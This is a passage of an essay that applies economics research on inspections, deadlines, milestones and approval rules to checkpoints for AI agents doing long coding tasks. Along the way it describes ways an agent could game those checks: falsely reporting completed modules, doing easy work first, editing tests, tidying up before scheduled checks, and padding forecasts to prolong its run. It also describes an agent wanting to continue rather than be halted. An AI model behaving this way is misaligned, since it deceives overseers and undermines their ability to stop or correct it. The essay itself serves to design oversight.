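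Partial results also give the overseer more time to check. If each completed hour leaves modules worth 0.5 to the company even after a halt, the overseer loses half as much on a long task, and a check is worthwhile until three hours and twenty minutes. An overseer who can't check early could ask the agent to deliver the work in pieces that the company can keep.

The agent should not choose when its progress is checked. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, studies a startup that proposes its own reporting terms to an investor and wants the funding to last as long as possible. If the project looks promising, the startup promises only to report when it is complete. If it doesn't, the startup also promises to disclose at an interim deadline if it has missed the first milestone, and it sets that deadline as late as the investor will accept. In the running example, the agent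 would propose a check after an hour and forty minutes, which is so late that the overseer gains nothing by accepting.

### How good the check has to be

Most checks miss something. Suppose the check at hour 1 finds a long task with probability a and never mistakes a short task for a long one. The overseer loses 1 on each long task that the check finds and 3 on each one it misses, so starting is worth

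1.25 − 0.75 × [a + 3(1 − a)] = 1.5a − 1.

Letting the task run is worthwhile only if the check finds at least two-thirds of long tasks (a ≥ 2/3). If it finds only 60 percent, the overseer would do better to halt every task at the start. At hour 1, raising the false alarm rate is just as harmful as raising the share of long tasks missed by the same amount. If the check wrongly flags one short task in ten, it has to find at least 77 percent of the long ones.

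A later check can examine more work but save less time. In the table's example, the check improves with each half hour.

| Hour of the check | Long tasks it finds | Share it must find for starting to pay | Value of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 80% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 89% | 0.07 |

The check at hour 1 is the best of these, although it misses one long task in five. The overseer still has to subtract the cost of checking. If an engineer's time costs 0.25, none of these checks is worth making, and the overseer should halt the task at the start.

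Even a perfect check is not always worthwhile. Suppose a check at hour 1 lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.5. If the chance of a long task is below 25 percent, the check so rarely finds one that the overseer should let the task run unchecked. Above 75 percent, the overseer should halt the task immediately. The check is most valuable at 62.5 percent, where an overseer with no information is indifferent between running the task and halting it.

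### What the agent has to show

The migration has 340 modules. If they are all equally hard, an agent with a short task converts 68 of them in the first hour and an agent with a long task converts 26. The overseer can announce beforehand that the task will end after one hour unless 68 modules pass their tests. Companies set similar limits for contractors. For example, Jetfax had three rounds of concept generation and evaluation to find a fax hardware design for Xerox's multifunction printer, according to Rahmani and Ramachandran (2021).

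An agent could meet the target on a long task by converting the easiest modules first. To prevent this, a separate program could randomly choose the modules for the first hour, as far as the dependencies between them allow.

The agent could also report 68 modules when it has finished only 26. The overseer can catch this by testing a few of the reported modules, again chosen at random. Testing one module exposes the false report 62 percent of the time, just short of the required two-thirds. Testing two exposes it 86 percent of the time, and testing three 95 percent. If each test reduces the payoff by 0.1, three tests are best, and the payoff from starting is about 0.12. The method fails if the agent can predict which modules will be tested or edit the tests.

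### Deciding and keeping score

An agent that has converted 26 modules in an hour has 314 left, which will take about 12 hours at the same pace. The overseer can compare that figure with the value of the finished service without asking the agent for a forecast. The reviewer's form could leave out the hours already spent.

An early check also limits the harm from sunk-cost bias. At hour 1, even an overseer who counts all of the hours already spent in favor of continuing will stop a long task. At hour 2, an overseer who counts only half of them will let it continue.

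Each report should include the expected hours left and the chance of finishing by a stated time, so that it can be scored. A common score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the task finished in time and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a 90 percent chance and misses that time scores 0.81, while one that gives 40 percent and also misses it scores 0.16. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real belief, so a high average over many tasks suggests that the forecasts are poor or misleading.

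Halted tasks have no finishing time, so a record of completed tasks alone would be misleading. The overseer could randomly choose one in twenty of the tasks that fail the check and let them run to the end. This shows whether the halts were justified, but with a perfect check at hour 1, it lowers the overseer's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.425.

### Fixed or random timing

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask whether a regulator should announce its inspections. In their model, a firm gains from a reputation for quality. Its quality changes over time, and effort that the regulator can't see makes high quality more likely. Each inspection costs the regulator a fixed amount and reveals the firm's current quality.

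If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect on fixed dates, because it can then wait until it is uncertain enough for an inspection to be worth the cost. If it mainly wants to encourage effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. A firm that knows the date has little reason to work hard just after an inspection and a strong reason to tidy up before the next one, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". When both aims matter, the best schedule can start with a period without inspections, followed by some inspections at a fixed date and random ones after that.

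Random timing can substantially reduce how often inspections are needed. Suppose the quality of an agent's work has a chance to change once every 10 hours on average, and the burden of effort to the agent is half the benefit of a good reputation. If discounting is negligible, the formulas of Varas and colleagues imply that fixed inspections must come at least every 6.9 hours to keep the agent working, while random ones need to come only every 10 hours on average.

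A fixed check is better in the running example because effort doesn't change the length of the task. Choosing at random among the three hours in the earlier table would make starting worth 0.13 on average, compared with 0.20 for a check at hour 1. But an agent that knows the hour might be able to tidy its files so that the check finds a smaller share of long tasks. If that share drops from 80 percent to below about 75 percent, random timing is better.

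*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023) models a principal who fires the agent if an inspection reveals shirking, which is closer to halting an AI agent mid-task. In this model, periodic inspections are best if the agent's work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents a breakdown. By analogy, an overseer might schedule reviews for an AI agent that is looking for a bug and make surprise checks on one that handles live payments.

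Surprise checks mainly counter withheld results, because the agent has less time to clean up before the overseer looks. They make "almost done" easier to verify only if the inspection measures the remaining work. The model also relies on reputation, which may matter little to an AI agent that works on one task and then stops. However, an AI agent can leave a complete log. If the agent can't alter that log, an overseer who looks at hour 6 can read what it did at hour 2, so there is less need for surprise.

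The regulator in this model also has to commit to its inspection schedule, whether fixed or random. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies inspections without that commitment and finds that periodic ones achieve the most compliance. These inspections stop while the firm is reporting its own non-compliance. An overseer could similarly suspend routine checks while an agent repairs a fault it has disclosed, though an agent might then report faults to avoid being checked.

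### Deadlines for an agent that wants to continue

*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm whose project has an uncertain scope. An expert who knows more about the project than the firm does wants to prolong his employment. The best long-term contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches.

A simple example suggests why the payments shrink. Suppose an agent gains 0.5 from each hour it stays on, and the deadline is hour 8. If it discovers at hour 2 that the work should stop, it gives up six hours by admitting this, so it needs a payment of 3. At hour 6 it needs only 1. A later deadline would raise these payments, which gives the firm a reason to set an early one. In his earlier thesis, *Optimal project termination with an informed agent* (2016), Madsen found that the best contract ends some projects too early but none too late.

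If the firm can also learn from the project's output, the deadline starts hard and softens as performance declines. "Soft" here means that the date depends on results, whereas Green and Taylor's soft deadline ends the task at random. An overseer applying this result would ignore small variations in the early results but adjust the date in response to later ones.

The payments discourage an agent from withholding bad news, and the deadline limits how long it can keep claiming to be nearly finished. But the payments work only if the agent values them. Rewarding an AI agent during training for recommending a halt could also teach it to abandon good work. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar side effect in *DMAIC-Bench* when its instructions gave credit for justified stops.

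### Approval standards the overseer cannot raise

Some checkpoints decide whether finished work goes live. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this kind of decision with a company that tests a drug and a regulator that approves or rejects it. The company pays for the tests and wants approval whether or not the drug is good. A regulator that hasn't committed to a standard demands a lot of evidence because the company pays for it. The company expects this and gives up sooner when results are poor. If the regulator can commit in advance, it chooses a more lenient standard, so the company persists for longer and both are better off.

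Suppose the new payments service has a 40 percent chance of being sound. A sound service passes every test, and a flawed one passes each test half the time. Going live gives the overseer a payoff of 10 if the service is sound and −10 if it is flawed, and gives the agent 10 either way. Each test lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and the overseer's by 0.5.

The agent is willing to start testing if approval requires three passes, but not if it requires four. But after three passes, the overseer would want another test, because the service still has a 16 percent chance of being flawed. An agent that foresees this runs no tests, so the overseer rejects the service and gets a payoff of 0. If the overseer commits in advance to approving after three passes, the agent runs the tests and the overseer's payoff is about 2.1.

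A binding standard could deter an agent from withholding results if it specifies which evidence the agent must produce. Henry and Ottaviani note that their conclusions hold even if the company sees the results privately and can prove them, provided the regulator can see how long the research lasted. For an AI agent, the overseer would need a record of when each test ran. Once the overseer knows a test has finished, the agent can't explain its silence by saying the result isn't ready.

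The assumption that testing burdens the agent is the most likely to fail. An agent that gains from running may welcome more tests, while the overseer pays for the computing. The overseer would then not need a lenient standard. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator that considers research costs may commit to a stricter standard than it would apply without commitment, to discourage the testing of unpromising drugs. An overseer who pays for an AI agent's tests may have a similar reason to be strict.

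### Milestones

Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, compares attempting a project in a single breakthrough with working through two easier stages, the first of which ends in a verifiable result. If the single breakthrough takes 10 hours on average and each stage takes 5, then with 20 hours left, the staged approach succeeds 91 percent of the time and the direct approach 86 percent. With only 2 hours left, the staged approach succeeds 6 percent of the time and the direct approach 18 percent, because the agent rarely has time to finish both stages.

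When the two approaches are equally fast on average, Kim's best contract depends on how much the project is worth compared with its running cost:

- For a project with a low return, the agent works directly towards the final result.
- For a project with a high return, it works in stages throughout.
- In between, it starts in stages. If it completes the first stage by an interim deadline, it gets more time, and otherwise it switches to the direct approach.

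If splitting a project slows the work a lot, milestones are worthwhile only when the return is very high. So an overseer shouldn't split a migration into stages just to have something to inspect.

When an agent reaches a milestone can also be informative. In Wolf (2018), *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, a good project is more likely to reach the first milestone early. The best contract rewards an early success with more time for the second stage. If the milestone comes late, a new agent takes over, and if it comes later still, the project ends.

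Wolf's employee has a reason to delay the milestone, because a pessimistic employer has to promise a larger bonus for the second stage. An unpaid AI agent has no such reason, and since early success gets it more time, it is more likely to claim the milestone before reaching it. Replacing the agent may also help less than replacing a person. A new copy of the same model would look at the problem afresh but would probably have the same incentive to continue.

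Milestones work best against claims that the task is nearly finished, because the overseer can test a completed stage but not a forecast. They work less well when the agent uses work already done as an argument against stopping. Each completed stage leaves less work to do and makes the next halt harder to justify, so an agent could do the easy stages first and leave the doubtful one until the overseer has a good reason to continue.

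### Evidence from public projects

Oversight can also slow the work it is supposed to protect. In *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects*, Calvo, Cui and Serpa (2018) examined 262,857 US federal projects carried out by 54,739 contractors for 71 agencies. Officers actively monitored a contractor's operations if the project's expected budget was above a threshold, but waived most of these checks if it was below. The threshold was $150,000, according to Haynes's *Optimizing Oversight for Improved Project Delivery*, an article from McGill University. Projects just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be similar, so comparing them shows the effect of oversight.

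Oversight increased delays by 6.1 to 13.8 percent and cost overruns by 1.4 to 1.6 percent. It did the most harm when the contractor was new to public projects, when the work was labour-intensive, and when the contract combined a fixed fee with performance incentives. It did the least harm, and sometimes helped, when the contractor was experienced, when the work relied on machines, and when the agency paid for time and materials. Serpa suggests in Haynes's article that frequent reporting and paperwork slow contractors down, but calls this conjecture.

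If checks slowed the migration by the same proportions, a short task would take about 5.3 to 5.7 hours. The perfect check at hour 1 would then be worth 0.33 to 0.42 instead of 0.5. Software that collects evidence without interrupting the agent might avoid most of this loss.

These results are only a rough guide to AI agents. The comparison applies to projects near the threshold, and delays and overruns don't show whether officers prevented fraud or stopped projects that weren't worth finishing. In the running example, the whole benefit of a check comes from stopping tasks that aren't worth finishing. The payment result is still suggestive, because a contractor who is paid for time benefits from prolonging the work, as does an agent with a stake in continuing.

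Other public projects have benefited from monitoring. Gori, Lattarulo and Mariani (2021) found that a law in Tuscany sped up the delivery of strategic works managed by local authorities by having the regional government monitor those works. The region monitored the public bodies in charge of the works, whereas the US officers monitored contractors, which may partly explain the difference in results.

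### How checkpoints fail

A checkpoint can change the work in ways that make it harder to assess. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) reports that in Chile, auctions for public contracts underwent more than twice as many audit checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many infractions in them. Audits then led public bodies to use fewer auctions, even though auctions are the more transparent procedure. An AI agent might run fewer tests if failed tests often lead to a halt during its training. The overseer would see fewer test runs per module, or rising milestone scores with no improvement on tests the agent has never seen.

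Reviewers can also become tired or rushed. US patent examiners, who have a quota to meet every two weeks, used to bunch their work around the deadlines. Frakes and Wasserman (2024) found in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* that bonuses tied to daily measures, which the patent office added in 2011, greatly reduced this bunching without making the examiners less accurate. An engineer who launches twenty agents at nine o'clock, each with a check after one hour, will have twenty reviews to do at ten. Staggering the starts would spread the reviews out.

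Approvals that get faster as the day goes on may mean that reviewers are tired. An overseer can test for this more directly by adding work with known faults to the queue. If reviewers find fewer than two-thirds of the disguised long tasks at hour 1, the check is not good enough to justify starting tasks like those in the running example.

Shin's readers judged compliance poorly from the models' text alone, but Smyth and colleagues caught false claims by checking the record of opened files. This suggests that a reviewer with ten minutes should read the record before the agent's summary.

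Training the agent on its reports creates another problem. Rewarding reports that pass a checkpoint favours persuasive ones, as in Lang and colleagues' theory of deceptive inflation. Rewarding accurate forecasts is safer, but an agent can make a forecast come true by working slowly. If it predicts nine hours for a five-hour task and then takes nine, it gets a perfect score and runs four hours longer than necessary. The overseer might detect this if finishing times match the forecasts unusually closely, or if a copy of the agent that made no forecast finishes sooner. To keep some reports as independent evidence, a developer could exclude a random share of checkpoints from training.

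A halting rule is also useless if nobody enforces it. In the running example, ignoring a failed check has the same effect as failing to detect a long task. Starting is worth −0.25 if the check at hour 1 is perfect but the overseer acts on it only half the time. If the check finds 85 percent of long tasks and the overseer halts three-quarters of those, only 64 percent of all long tasks stop, and starting is again a mistake.

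The company can detect this by counting how often tasks met the condition for a halt and how often they stopped. The engineer who launched the task may be the most reluctant to stop it, so a program could enforce the halt automatically and a colleague could decide on any exceptions. The colleague should record the reason for each exception and a new estimate of the hours left. The company can score that estimate when the task ends.
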